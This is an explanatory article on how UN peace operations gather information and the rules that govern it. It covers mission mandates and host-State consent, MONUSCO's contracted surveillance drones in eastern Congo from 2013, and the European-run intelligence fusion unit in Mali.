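# Surveillance and data technologies in UN peace operations and the rules that governed them

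## How UN peace operations work and why they gather information

A United Nations peace operation is a field mission that a UN body sends to a country or region to help end a conflict or keep one from returning. Peacekeeping operations have soldiers or police, while special political missions are civilian and range from a mediator's small office to large teams that support a political transition. All of them need to know what is happening around them, and for decades they learned it from patrols, observation posts and conversation. Since 2013 they have also used surveillance drones, intelligence units, shared databases and, lately, software that forecasts violence. These tools intensified an old dispute over information gathering. Governments and armed groups in a war rarely want an outsider to see everything, and local people may be harmed if the information reaches someone who would use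 it against them.

### Who sends a mission, runs it and pays for it

The Security Council authorises almost every mission. It has fifteen members, five of which (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold a veto. The Council passes a resolution that sets the mission's mandate (its tasks), an end date and a ceiling on personnel. In November 2026 it renewed the mission in the Central African Republic for a year and cut the ceiling for soldiers by 2,046, to 12,000, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026).

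A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, and a mission can close if no resolution renews it. The mission in Western Sahara closed on 31 October 2026 after 35 years. Russia had vetoed an American draft, and a rival Russian text for a one-year renewal fell short of nine votes, according to Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping chief warns of ‘security vacuum’ as Blue Helmets leave Lebanon* (2026).

The UN has deployed 71 peacekeeping operations and 40 special political missions since 1948, according to the General Assembly's president at the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General* in August 2026. UN Peacekeeping's *Peacekeeping factsheet* still lists eleven current operations, but it includes Western Sahara, which should no longer be counted, so the true figure in early December 2026 is ten. They range from small observer groups in Kashmir and the Middle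 East to large forces in South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The force in Abyei, a territory that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, has a mandate until November 2027, according to Alwihda Info's *Abyei* (2026). The force in Lebanon, which had about 7,500 peacekeepers in November, stops work at the end of the year, which will leave nine operations. Lebanon's army must take over from the force, which was still preparing to leave when Schneid (2026) wrote *The Challenge Facing Lebanon’s Army as U.N. Peacekeepers Prepare to Leave*.

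The Secretary-General and the Secretariat, the UN's civil service, direct the operations day to day. The Secretariat's Department of Peace Operations in New York oversees the peacekeeping missions, and another department oversees most of the political ones. In the field, a head of mission, usually a civilian, has authority over the force commander, the police chief and the civilian offices.

The UN has no army, so troop-contributing countries lend it soldiers and much of their equipment. The UN reimburses these countries at rates that member States review every three years. A contingent takes its operational orders from the UN commander, but its home government keeps disciplinary and criminal jurisdiction over the soldiers, and contingent commanders sometimes check with their capitals before obeying a risky order. Most peacekeepers come from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly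 developing countries. The bloc also includes most of the States that host missions, so its members have an interest in what a mission is allowed to watch, both as troop contributors and as hosts.

The General Assembly develops peacekeeping policy, mainly through its Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations, known as the C-34. In the United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2026), members describe the Committee as the only UN forum with a mandate to review the whole question of peacekeeping, but acknowledge that the Security Council is responsible for the overall political direction of missions. The Committee makes its recommendations by consensus, so a few determined States can weaken language on a new technology or keep it out. In 2026 its members asked the Secretariat to report on the risks and opportunities of artificial intelligence for the safety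 of mission staff.

All member States share the cost of peacekeeping according to a fixed scale. The Assembly's budget committee approved $5.1 billion for the year from July 2026, down 10 per cent (United Nations, *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*). Many States pay late or in part. Missions therefore began their budget year in July 2025 $2 billion short, and the UN cut about a quarter of its peacekeeping personnel, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in The National's *Global peacekeeper numbers at lowest point in 25 years* (2026). By the middle of 2026, arrears across the regular budget, peacekeeping and two tribunals had passed $6.5 billion, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026).

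Those cuts have closed bases and reduced air support, which has weakened missions' awareness of their surroundings, according to Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping missions under strain as funding cuts and new threats grow* (2026). When a base closes, the mission loses its patrols there and their contact with local people. Patrols can ask villagers why a market was empty that morning, so sensors are only a partial replacement, even if they look like a cheap one.

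### What a host State has agreed to

Peacekeeping rests on three principles, which the Special Committee restates every year. The parties to the conflict consent to the mission. The mission is impartial, so it applies its mandate to all sides alike and can act when one of them breaks an agreement or attacks civilians. Its troops use force only in self-defence or in defence of the mandate, which in many missions includes protecting civilians from physical violence.

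Consent separates peacekeeping from peace enforcement, in which the Security Council can authorise coercion without the parties' agreement. The consent of the host State, the country where the mission works, matters most because a mission can hardly function if the government, which controls airports and visas, opposes it. Some armed groups may have accepted the mission by signing a peace agreement, while others may have accepted neither.

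The mission's day-to-day powers are set out in a status-of-forces agreement, a treaty between the UN and the host State, rather than in the State's consent to the mission. Most of these agreements follow a model that the Secretary-General issued in 1990, long before missions flew drones. They give the mission freedom of movement across the country, the right to run its own radio and other communications, and immunity from local courts for official acts.

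Permission for a particular flight or sensor is a third matter, and the law supports arguments on both sides. A mission can argue that its freedom of movement covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and that a right to move through a country includes a right to look at it. A host government can answer that under international aviation law every State has complete sovereignty over its airspace, and that no treaty clause about patrols gave that away. The Special Committee's 2026 report contains support for both positions. Its members call on host States to ensure freedom of movement in line with the status-of-forces agreement, but they also write that the use of drones requires authorisation and clearance from the host State. The drone requirement appears in a paragraph about carrying medical supplies, but its wording covers drone operations in general, and elsewhere in the report the members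 tie all new technology to respect for the host's sovereignty.

The two positions are compatible if clearance means coordination, in which the mission files its route and air traffic control keeps other aircraft away. They conflict when a government treats clearance as permission that it may refuse. The government can then welcome a mission, sign the agreement and still control what the mission can see from the air.

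### Why the UN avoided the word "intelligence"

States gather intelligence against other States, but for a long time most of them did not want the UN to do the same. The UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members, and collecting information without a government's knowledge seemed to breach that principle. Dag Hammarskjöld, Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, regretted the lack of intelligence but held that the UN must have "clean hands", a remark that a master's thesis, *The UN, Peacekeeping, and the Troubled Concept of Intelligence* (2022), takes from a later history. There was also a practical worry that the UN would struggle to keep secrets, because almost every State is a member and its staff come from all of them. *Demystifying Intelligence in UN Peace Operations* (Abilova and Novosseloff, 2016) traces the taboo to this tension between an open, multilateral body and work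 that people associate with covert methods. UN officials preferred to speak of "information" rather than "intelligence".

The UN avoided the word "intelligence", but its force in the Congo from 1960 to 1964, which Hammarskjöld himself launched, gathered it. The force faced an armed secession in the province of Katanga and foreign mercenaries fighting for the secession. It set up a Military Information Branch, whose staff intercepted radio messages, questioned detained mercenaries and used aerial photographs to find hostile aircraft. The branch closed when the force left, and headquarters built nothing permanent on the experience.

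In the 1990s UN troops were present during genocide in Rwanda and Bosnia and did not stop it, and critics partly blamed poor intelligence. For almost four years, from 1995 to 1999, the peacekeeping department's Situation Centre in New York had an intelligence unit. Its officers were on loan from France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, four of the Security Council's five permanent members. The arrangement was easy to distrust because the officers might also serve their own governments' interests. It ended after the General Assembly told the Secretariat to phase out staff whom governments lent for free.

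In 2000, a panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi reviewed peacekeeping and broke the taboo on the word "intelligence" in its report. It asked for UN forces to have the "field intelligence and other capabilities" they needed to defend themselves against violent challengers. It also proposed an information and analysis unit at headquarters, which member States declined to create. Abilova and Novosseloff judge that the call for field intelligence also went largely unanswered, and they blame misunderstanding of the word.

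Missions moved faster than headquarters, and from the mid-2000s the UN set up two offices in its larger operations. The Joint Operations Centre follows current events and coordinates the response to a crisis. The Joint Mission Analysis Centre (JMAC) combines material from soldiers, police and civilians into assessments of what may come next. In 2006, intelligence guided UN operations against gangs in Cité Soleil, a slum in Haiti. The current rules for JMACs, the UN Department of Peace Operations' *Joint Mission Analysis Centres (JMAC)* (2020), require one in every integrated mission, meaning a mission that works under a common plan with the other UN bodies in the country. They place the JMAC in the office of the mission's chief of staff and make it one of the last units to close when a mission shuts down.

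In 2014 the Secretariat asked an expert panel led by Jane Holl Lute, a former senior UN and American official, to review the technology peacekeepers were using in the field. The panel reported at the turn of the year that missions lacked tools that armies, companies and many ordinary people already took for granted. It urged wider use of surveillance drones, which the UN had first flown over eastern Congo in 2013. In June 2015 a second, broader panel on peace operations called for better information management and much stronger analysis.

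More sensors help when a mission fails for lack of information, but Abilova and Novosseloff thought the main problems were "islands of information" that nobody joined up, too few trained analysts, and leaders unused to working with intelligence. They advised the UN to put analysis and sharing ahead of collection. They also wanted an agreed definition of intelligence, which the UN did not have when they wrote. In 2017 it adopted a policy on "peacekeeping-intelligence", its own term for information acquired without clandestine methods.

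### From a warning to a patrol

In an invented example of how these offices work together, a village trader tells a local UN liaison assistant that about forty armed men have camped in a nearby forest and are asking which families have sons in the army.

The trader has agreed to talk to one person, but may not have agreed to anything more. The assistant has to find out during the conversation whether she also agrees to a written record. The UN's rules forbid paying sources or using children as sources. Information can first leak at this stage, before anyone enters it into a computer, if a neighbour sees the two together or a militiaman finds the assistant's number in her phone.

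The assistant reports to the nearest base, and the base reports to the JOC, where a duty officer logs the type of incident, the time and the place. Many people in a mission can read such a log. The rules require staff to keep sensitive sources confidential in external reports and in widely circulated internal ones, so the log should leave out the source's name. Even then, a description such as "a trader" may identify the source in a village with only two traders. The entry also gives the location of families at risk, which identifies no individual but could still help someone attack them.

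The military intelligence branch wants to confirm the camp and asks for a drone. The flight needs the host State's clearance, and if the forty men are friends of the local army, the army learns from the request where the mission is looking. If a troop-contributing country owns the aircraft, the images may pass through that country's operators and computers before any UN analyst sees them. The officers in charge of the flight are accountable for where the footage goes.

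An analyst in the JMAC compares the trader's account with the images, recent patrol reports and the record of earlier attacks in the district, and concludes that a raid is likely within days. The analyst is responsible for the quality of that judgement, including how much of it rests on one witness. Others decide how to respond, and under the 2020 policy the JMAC does not normally recommend a course of action unless the mission's leaders ask. It must, however, pass on any sign of human rights abuses to the mission's human rights staff.

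The head of mission and the force commander decide how to respond to a warning. They can send a patrol, or they can alert the national army, since the host State has the primary responsibility for protecting its own people. Alerting the army means sharing information outside the UN, which under the policy requires the head of mission's consent. Sharing with national security forces also requires human rights due diligence, a UN procedure meant to keep the organization from helping units that commit abuses. The two leaders can also wait, because they lack a helicopter or confidence in the source. Missions often have a warning and do not act on it in time, a problem researchers study as the alert-response gap. Better sensors do not reduce this gap if the delay begins with the leaders' decision. The Special Committee wants senior leaders, in the field and at headquarters, to be accountable for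 carrying out protection mandates.

Before sending the patrol, the contingent's commander may want to consult the home government. Soldiers at an army checkpoint may then ask for a permit. The status-of-forces agreement promises free movement, but in practice the officer at the checkpoint decides whether to honor it. If the peacekeepers get through and drive straight to the trader's door to thank her, they expose her as a source and undo every precaution taken to protect her name.

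Responsibility for a mistake depends on who made it. Analysts who find possible misconduct by UN staff must report it at once to the mission's conduct and discipline office, which can refer it to investigators. These include the UN's internal oversight office, which issued 421 investigation reports and 55 audits on peace operations in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee, 30th plenary meeting* (2026). A soldier who sold the footage would face the courts of the country that sent him. The trader could not normally sue the mission in her own country's courts, because the agreement that lets the patrol use the road also gives the UN immunity there.

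## Surveillance drones in eastern Congo from 2013

The first drones controlled by a UN mission took off on 3 December 2013 from Goma, a city in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They flew for MONUSCO, the UN's stabilisation mission in the country, whose roughly 17,000 soldiers had to cover a territory almost as large as Western Europe. Earlier missions had worked alongside drones that national contingents or allied forces brought and controlled. MONUSCO decided where its own drones flew, and the UN owned the images.

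### From the fall of Goma to resolution 2098

The mission had wanted drones since 2006, but its attempts to get them in 2006–07 and 2008–09 failed. Dorn and Webb (2017), in *Eyes in the sky for peacekeeping*, blame reluctance inside the mission and slow procurement. Drones had already been used in Congo in 2006, when a European Union force helped to secure the presidential election. The force's Belgian drones spotted small arms coming over the Congo River in dugout canoes. They also revealed that the Congolese government was bringing in tanks by rail, in breach of Security Council resolutions. The government therefore had reason to be wary of drones, but by 2013 it had a stronger reason to want them.

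In November 2012 the M23, a rebel group of former Congolese soldiers, captured Goma although UN troops were in the city. UN experts reported that Rwanda had sent the rebels weapons and troops, which Rwanda denied. The M23 left on 1 December, but the UN's embarrassment strengthened the position of Hervé Ladsous, the French diplomat who ran UN peacekeeping and wanted to modernise its equipment. *Les drones aériens dans les opérations de paix* (Longuet, 2024) dates the UN's first call for interested drone suppliers to 28 November, eight days after Goma fell. In a letter to the Security Council on 27 December, quoted in Security Council Report's *February 2013 Monthly Forecast* (2013), Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon argued that the mission needed drones "to permit timely decision-making".

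Ladsous presented a plan for three drones to the Council behind closed doors on 8 January 2013. Rwanda, which had joined the Council a week earlier, opposed it until a full assessment had been done. Its objection became known through Reuters' *Rwanda opposes use of drones by the UN in eastern Congo* (2013), which paraphrased it as saying that Africa must not become a "laboratory for foreign intelligence devices". DW quoted the actual words of Olivier Nduhungirehe, Rwanda's deputy ambassador, as "a laboratory for intelligence devices from overseas". He also complained that nobody knew whether the drones would gather intelligence from Kigali, Kampala and Bujumbura, the capitals of Rwanda, Uganda and Burundi.

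Rwanda had an interest in opposing the drones, since flights over the border might collect evidence of its support for the M23. Even so, its concern about where the intelligence would end up had some substance. China and Russia shared it, according to RUSI's *Drones in the Service of Peace*, and civil-society groups with no stake in the war later raised much the same concern.

Congo's government readily consented to the drones, which it expected to be used mainly to watch its neighbours and their allies. *Kinshasa, Kampala back UN plan for eastern Congo drones* (de Ryhove, 2013) reported that Congo's information minister welcomed them as a way to manage the border with Rwanda, and that Uganda's defence minister accepted them on condition that the UN did not use them for combat.

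After further explanations from UN officials, the Council's members agreed in principle, by letter rather than by vote. Khan (2013), in *Letter dated 22 January 2013 from the President of the Security Council*, told the Secretary-General that the members took note of his intention and regarded the "trial use" of drones in Congo as consistent with a case-by-case approach. This was without prejudice to other UN bodies' continuing study of the legal, financial and technical implications, so the drones could fly while the legal questions stayed open. On the same day, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, asked at a press conference how drones would contribute to peace, but he soon dropped his opposition. The UN sent its formal request for proposals to companies three days later, according to Inner City Press, a small outlet that covers the UN.

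In February Ladsous told reporters that the drones would fly only with the express permission of Congo and the neighbouring countries, IPS reported. He refused to call them drones, a word people associated with American missile strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, and preferred "unmanned aerial vehicles". By December the promise to seek the neighbours' permission had weakened. IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, described the drones as flying with Congo's consent, while the UN had only informed Rwanda and Uganda. Only Congo could refuse flights in its airspace, but a drone flying near the border could film the territory on the other side.

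The Council added drones to the mission's mandate on 28 March 2013, in resolution 2098. The resolution mentions them only in a paragraph that tells the mission to observe and report on flows of soldiers, arms and related equipment across Congo's eastern border. It also created the Force Intervention Brigade, a unit of about 3,000 troops with orders to "neutralize" armed groups, by attacking them if necessary. Andrews (2017), in *Drones in the DRC*, points out that border monitoring was still the only task for which the Council had named drones when it renewed the mandate in 2016, and she urges the UN to keep strictly to it. But MONUSCO also used its drones to track militias far from any border, look for illegal mines and check targets for the brigade. Before a tense election, it moved several of them to the capital, Kinshasa, on the other side of the country. Ban's letter had asked for drones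 to improve the mission's awareness in general, so the wider use had some basis. Still, the States that had worried that drones would gather more than the UN had announced were right.

### The aircraft, the contractors and the analysts

The UN first asked troop-contributing countries for drones. According to Longuet, no country that had them was willing to send them, so the UN hired a company. Selex ES, an Italian firm now part of Leonardo, won a three-year contract on 31 July 2013, with an option for two more years. Rees (2013) noted in *Selex ES to Supply Surveillance UAS for United Nations Peace Keeping Missions* that the UN had never before hired a civilian operator to fly drones. The service included five aircraft and cost €10 million a year, about one per cent of the mission's annual budget of $1.35 billion.

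The Falco is a fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of about seven metres and a maximum take-off weight of 490 kilograms, including 70 kilograms of sensors and other payload, according to FlightGlobal. It can fly for 12 to 14 hours. Published figures for its range vary from 150 to 250 kilometres, and the Secretary-General gave 200. The aircraft carried ordinary and infrared cameras for day and night. One of the five also had a synthetic aperture radar, which uses radio echoes to image the ground through cloud. The first cameras were poor, and until better cameras arrived the mission still relied on people leaning out of helicopters with zoom lenses. Dorn and Webb regard the night flights as the largest change, because UN aircraft had mostly stayed on the ground after dark, when much of the smuggling and many of the attacks took place.

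Selex sent about ten people, including pilots, sensor operators and mechanics, most of them Americans who had worked with drones over Afghanistan and Iraq. They operated and maintained the aircraft, while military officers from Britain, India, Pakistan and Ireland planned and directed the missions. Lieutenant Colonel Tony Kerbey, who led the drone unit, gave a figure of about 520 missions a year in an article for MONUSCO's website. At that rate, each mission cost the UN about €19,000, not counting its own staff.

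Civilian and military offices both made requests for the drones. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Humanitarian Response* (Gilman, 2014) explained that these offices had equal access to the drones, which were under the authority of the mission's civilian head, not its force commander. Gilman, who worked for OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, also wrote that all data, images and analysis were and would remain UN property. However, the private company's employees operated the cameras, so they saw the images before most UN staff did.

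Few people were available to study the drones' pictures. Dorn and Webb put the drone cell at about half a dozen people and the mission's Joint Mission Analysis Centre at 15, where a comparable American operation would have had several hundred. Fiona Blyth, a former British Army intelligence officer, had already warned in The Global Observatory's *UN Peacekeeping Deploys Unarmed Drones to Eastern Congo* that the UN's call to suppliers covered pilots and maintenance but not analysis. Lieutenant Colonel Matt White, a British officer who ran the drones until October 2015, called the work fascinating but frustrating: "You know you could do more."

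The contract had advantages for the UN. Companies can often supply new equipment faster than armies can, and their staff do not count towards a mission's troop ceiling. But when an intelligence officer from the UN mission in Mali, which had both kinds of drone unit, compared them in 2020, he clearly preferred the military one because armies had sturdier supply lines and adapted more easily to new requests. Contractors also raise a legal difficulty, because civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and a sensor operator who helps troops find a target may be doing so. Dorn and Webb conclude that the UN had to accept some responsibility for the operators' conduct and safety, including by providing armed guards.

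### Weather, forest and crashes

The mission started with two drones and expected three more by the end of March 2014, according to the Atlantic Council. But it could fly only one of the five at a time because it lacked staff and supplies, according to *The Democratic Republic of the Congo Serves as a Testing Ground*, an article in ADF, a military magazine for African officers. The drones could not fly in bad weather, so units that asked for help sometimes had to wait for the weather to clear. Their range also proved too short, which is why the UN asked for longer-range aircraft in Mali, according to *Peacekeepers in the Sky* (Puig Larrauri and Meier, 2015).

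Thermal cameras can detect a warm body through gaps in the leaves, but thick cloud blocks them, and only one aircraft had the radar that works in cloud. ADF and Gilman both overstated what the Falco's thermal cameras could do when they wrote that the cameras could see through heavy cloud and the forest canopy. Blyth, by contrast, expected dense vegetation and steep ground to hide the rebels. She quoted advice, attributed to Osama bin Laden in a document found in Mali, that fighters should use trees for cover from spying aircraft, and she thought Congo's rebels would find this easy.

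In 2014 a Falco drone crashed on farmland in Nyiragongo territory, north of Goma, and ruined part of a crop. UN officials visited the site and promised compensation, but according to a *Foreign Policy* report cited by Dorn and Webb, the payment did not come and the wreckage was not cleared for eight months. ADF describes what appears to be a separate accident the same year, in which a drone crashed while landing at Goma and needed significant repairs.

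The two accounts report no injuries on the ground in either crash, and the sum at stake in Nyiragongo must have been small compared with a €10 million contract. But the Nyiragongo case is the clearest test of accountability in the early drone programme. The person who lost the crop had no say over the flights and depended on the mission to keep its promise, because the UN has immunity in local courts.

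### What the flights achieved

The drones' best-documented success was a rescue on Lake Kivu on 5 May 2014, when a passenger boat capsized in strong winds with about 24 people aboard and few life vests. MONUSCO's drone team was nearby, practising how to guide small boats from the air with a Uruguayan river company. The team spotted the accident through the drone and directed the peacekeepers to the survivors. The mission counted 14 people saved, though Ameerah Haq, then the head of UN field support, later spoke of dozens. The rescue worked because the Uruguayans' boats were already on the water. If they had set out from barracks, they might have arrived too late.

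Dorn and Webb give dates for two other sightings, one of them from an internal mission memorandum. On 7 February 2014 a drone sent at short notice provided images of a possible clash between a militia and the Congolese army. On the night of 26 April another showed the body heat of 10 to 15 people on the Rwandan border, which was meant to help identify smugglers. Dorn and Webb mention no arrest or seizure that followed. In response to a request from the Special Committee, the Secretary-General reported in December 2014 that the drones had followed armed groups and found illegal charcoal production in a nature park. Kerbey added, without giving dates or places, that on several occasions a drone had confirmed or ruled out a reported threat to a village before troops set out. Ruling out threats is useful to a force with few soldiers and few roads.

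UN officials made much stronger claims about deterrence. The mission flew its drones without mufflers so that people would hear them, and local people reportedly called them lawnmowers. Martin Kobler, the head of the mission, said the drones had a psychological effect because everyone knew they were flying. Officials cited the surrender of 438 fighters from the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu rebel group, between May 2014 and January 2015. Mission leaders attributed the surrenders partly to the fighters' belief that drones had given the peacekeepers an advantage.

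Some fighters may have surrendered because of the drones, but the number of surrenders is not enough to establish this. Fighters had several other reasons to give up. The surrenders came in the voluntary phase of a disarmament campaign, with the threat of a forced phase to follow, and the Intervention Brigade had already helped to defeat the M23. A fair test would compare surrenders, or attacks on villages, in places and months with and without drone flights. Officials offered no such comparison.

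Andrews is wrong to link the drones to the break-up of the M23, because the group announced the end of its rebellion on 5 November 2013, four weeks before the first flight. Dorn and Webb credit the mission's attack helicopters and artillery for the break-up.

In December 2014, a year after the first take-off, the UN's expert panel on technology wrote that no mission should do without drones, except in specific political circumstances. Dorn sat on that panel, so his article is not an outsider's assessment. The UN had presented Congo as a trial on which later deployments would depend, and Ladsous was calling the country a "laboratory" by April 2014. Yet according to Longuet, even before the Council had confirmed the trial, the Secretariat had plans to send drones to Côte d'Ivoire or Sudan, so it is hard to see what result would have counted as a failure.

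Blyth's more basic doubt, in February 2013, was whether troops would act on warnings. She argued that UN troops who failed to protect civilians had often known about the danger but lacked the vehicles or the will to respond. Goma fits her argument, since peacekeepers were in the city when the M23 took it. Puig Larrauri and Meier added that drones would stop deterring armed men who noticed that nothing happened after one passed, while villagers who had seen the drone would expect help.

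### One aircraft for combat and for aid

Commanders of the Intervention Brigade used the drones for what they called target verification. Once they had located an enemy position, they sent a drone to check that the fighters were not among civilians, and then ordered in attack helicopters or ground troops. Some lawyers argue that a force with drones has a duty to use them before an attack, because the laws of war require feasible precautions to spare civilians. Critics reply that those laws bind peacekeepers only when the UN is a party to the conflict. That objection is weaker in eastern Congo than elsewhere, because the brigade was attacking rebel positions there.

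Aid agencies also used the drones. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, used one to examine roads, and in 2014 the mission offered its drones to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) more widely. A group of NGOs working in the Kivu provinces objected that July. Aid workers can cross front lines only if armed groups believe they are neutral. If an agency plans its deliveries with pictures from a drone that is also used to find targets, a militia commander has some reason to see the agency as part of the attack. The UN had painted the drones white and marked them with its initials, but this would not have helped, because the same drones flew both kinds of mission.

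Gilman told Puig Larrauri and Meier that the organisations objected less to the technology than to the plan to have it used for both military and humanitarian purposes by a mission that, in his view, had no humanitarian mandate. Puig Larrauri and Meier corrected him on the mandate. The Council had told MONUSCO to support humanitarian activity, and one of the mission's deputy heads also coordinated the UN's aid work in the country. Puig Larrauri and Meier added that missions and aid agencies already shared information for practical reasons.

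Both sides were partly right. The mission could show that it was allowed to help, but its mandate could not settle what armed groups would believe, which was what the organisations feared. Gilman's paper for OCHA acknowledged the difficulty. It left open whether drones under a civilian head of mission count as military equipment, which UN guidelines let aid agencies use only as a last resort, and suggested judging by how openly the mission dealt with local people. It advised aid agencies to use their own drones only in natural disasters and not in conflicts.

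### Who could see the footage

Within days of the first flight, IFEX published questions about who would have access to the pictures and how the UN would protect them from hackers. It also asked whether images gathered to study environmental damage might help someone find minerals that people would fight over, and whether drones sent to protect civilians could help the government watch vulnerable groups. IFEX had reason to think that surveillance would grow. A few months earlier, MONUSCO's force commander had told the Security Council that high-resolution images could serve as evidence and that peacekeepers might benefit from selective interception of signals.

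The UN could answer some of these concerns because the drones were unarmed, Congo had agreed to them, and the UN owned the data. The hardest question, whether the UN would share its images with national armies, remained open. MONUSCO's mandate included support for the Congolese government, and FDLR fighters surrendered to both UN and Congolese forces. The UN Joint Human Rights Office in Congo was documenting abuses by the Congolese army, and Ladsous had told the press that its soldiers appeared to be responsible for most of at least 126 rapes during the M23's offensive. Ladsous had also said he was open to sharing drone intelligence with African regional bodies, some of whose member States had a stake in the war. The UN did not adopt general rules on sharing with national forces until its 2017 peacekeeping-intelligence policy.

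The mission had no settled limit on how long it could keep drone images. In 2015, Puig Larrauri and Meier understood that the peacekeeping department was still working on standards. They worried that the images might outlast the mission, which could then no longer keep its promise to do no harm with them. They also noticed that when UN officials discussed consent to drones, they meant the consent of the State, not of the people under the flight path. A mission cannot ask every villager for consent when a drone covers hundreds of kilometres in a night. Puig Larrauri and Meier proposed telling communities when and why drones flew and listening to their complaints, a lower standard than consent but one that a mission could meet.

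Some troop-contributing countries feared that drones would replace their infantry battalions, for which the UN pays them. Others feared that footage would incriminate their soldiers. For civilians, that possibility is an argument in favour of drones, because a contingent that stays in its base during an attack can say it did not know about the attack unless the mission has a recording of the attackers on the road. The UN had not yet written the retention rules that would determine whether such a recording reached an investigator.

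### What the mission flies now

MONUSCO stayed with a contractor for its drones, while most of the drones in the UN's missions in Mali and the Central African Republic came from national contingents. Kerbey, writing in the drones' third year, expected an open competition for a new contract that would specify longer range and endurance. Leonardo's contract ran until November 2018. Inner City Press published a rival bidder's claim that it had won the $50 million competition for the next contract, but that the UN's procurement chief then refused the agreed terms and demanded a demonstration flight. That is one side of a commercial dispute. Leonardo kept the work, and in July 2020 it replaced the Falcos with a newer model, the Falco Evo.

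A Falco Evo crashed too, in Virunga National Park on 4 November 2022. South African soldiers recovered it after local people found the wreck, according to Abdul (2022), in *South African forces retrieve crashed UN peacekeeping Falco Evo drone*. The Evo was the mission's latest model as of March 2024, according to Longuet. In January 2025 the M23, which had taken up arms again, captured Goma for a second time, along with its airport. It is unclear which drones, if any, MONUSCO has been able to fly since.

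## The intelligence fusion unit in Mali

The UN had drones in Congo before it had enough people to study their pictures, but in Mali it asked for analysts as well. In 2014 seven European countries set up the All Sources Information Fusion Unit (ASIFU) inside MINUSMA, the UN's stabilisation mission in Mali. The unit flew drones, talked to local people, searched social media and combined the results into reports for the mission's commanders. African and Asian troops, who made up about 90 per cent of the mission's force, could not use the network where the unit kept its information.

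### How European officers came to run it

In 2012, Tuareg separatists and then Islamist groups seized the northern half of Mali. French troops drove the Islamists out of the towns early in 2013, and the Islamists turned to ambushes, suicide attacks and roadside bombs. MINUSMA took over from an African force on 1 July 2013. Six of its peacekeepers died that year and 39 in 2014, most of them in attacks.

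The mission already had a JMAC, and its military headquarters had an intelligence branch, the U2, but both were small. Hervé Ladsous, still head of UN peacekeeping, asked governments for an additional military unit and borrowed its name from NATO. The Netherlands and Norway led the response, joined by Sweden, Denmark, Germany, Finland and Estonia.

European armies also had their own reasons to take part. They had built up expensive intelligence units for the war in Afghanistan, which was winding down. *Europe's Return to UN Peacekeeping in Africa* (Karlsrud and Smith 2015) quotes a European official on these units: "if you don't use them, you lose them." Once the Nordic countries showed interest, their military advisers worked with UN planners to match the unit's specification to what their armies could offer. The unit therefore suited its contributors from the start, and nobody had to consider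 whether Senegalese or Bangladeshi officers could work in it.

Colonel van Dalen, who commanded the unit from February to August 2015, gives the contributors' view of the concept in *ASIFU*. He writes that Western armies had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan that commanders needed forecasts and an understanding of politics, trade and society, as well as reports on the enemy's current movements. ASIFU's brief was correspondingly wide, covering smuggling, the drug trade, ethnic tensions and "corruption and bad governance within Mali". This meant that foreign officers would be studying the government whose consent the mission needed.

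### Staff and sensors

The unit's headquarters in Bamako, the capital, began with 30 officers and had about 70 by the end of 2015. Its Analysis Fusion Cell wrote the main reports. Another section turned commanders' questions into tasks for the people and machines that collected information (called "sensors" in the military). By comparison, the JMAC had 24 staff and the U2 had about 15, most of them without intelligence experience.

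ASIFU also had two companies in the north. The Dutch-led company in Gao had 55 to 65 soldiers and started work in March 2014. A larger Swedish task force started in Timbuktu a year later. ASIFU sent no company to Kidal, the most dangerous northern sector, because its leaders thought it was too risky. Duursma, a researcher who interviewed ASIFU officers in Bamako, writes that the mission arguably needed one most in Kidal.

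The Dutch flew two kinds of drone, the rail-launched ScanEagle, with a range of about 90 kilometres, and the hand-launched Raven, with a range of at most 10. Heat and dust made flying difficult and spoiled the pictures. The UN would not reimburse the Dutch until its inspectors had approved the aircraft. The inspectors used the checklist for ordinary planes and asked about the condition of a rear wheel, which the drones did not have. Approval took almost half a year.

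Satellite images were of little help at first. ASIFU had sharp images of only eight small places, while its best images of the whole country had a resolution of 150 metres, far too coarse to show a vehicle.

The Gao company therefore relied heavily on talking to people. Some of its teams were trained to collect information from individuals, and others met officials and community leaders more openly. All the team members were European, few spoke good French, and interpreters for languages such as Bambara and Tamasheq were scarce. Their sector covered about 170,000 square kilometres, but they mostly stayed in and around the city of Gao, where they could at least talk to travellers from elsewhere. The Swedish task force concentrated on immediate threats. It had a reconnaissance platoon, small drones, an electronic warfare section and a laboratory that examined bombs and weapons.

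In Bamako, a few linguists who were also trained analysts searched news sites, Facebook and Twitter. Karlsrud and Smith were told that this open-source section provided a substantial part of ASIFU's output at little cost. The section followed the November 2015 attack on a Bamako hotel as it happened, and used the location data attached to posts to find individuals, including local leaders. Publishing those posts did not mean they had agreed to let a foreign military unit work out where they were.

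### From a question to a report

*The Evolution of Peacekeeping Intelligence* (Rietjens and Dorn 2017) is the fullest study of ASIFU. It is based on internal reports and procedures and on 93 interviews with people who served in the mission between March 2014 and December 2015. Rietjens also watched training exercises and spent two and a half weeks in Mali. Most of the interviewees were Dutch, and Rietjens teaches at the Dutch defence academy and is a reserve major. The criticism of ASIFU is more convincing because it came largely from the unit's own side. The descriptions of African battalions are weaker evidence because they mostly reflect what Europeans thought of them.

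Armies divide intelligence work into direction, collection, processing and dissemination. In the direction stage, the commander names the most important questions, and staff break them into smaller ones and decide which sensor to use for each. In Mali, the first force commander, Major General Jean Bosco Kazura of Rwanda, asked for little, and the mission had no overall campaign plan that staff could draw questions from. ASIFU therefore wrote its own list of questions, which ran to 75 pages and divided the whole of Malian society into political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information topics. One interviewee called it completely unworkable. The questions became more focused after a Danish major general, Michael Lollesgaard, took command in 2015, but they were often still too ambitious for the units that had to answer them.

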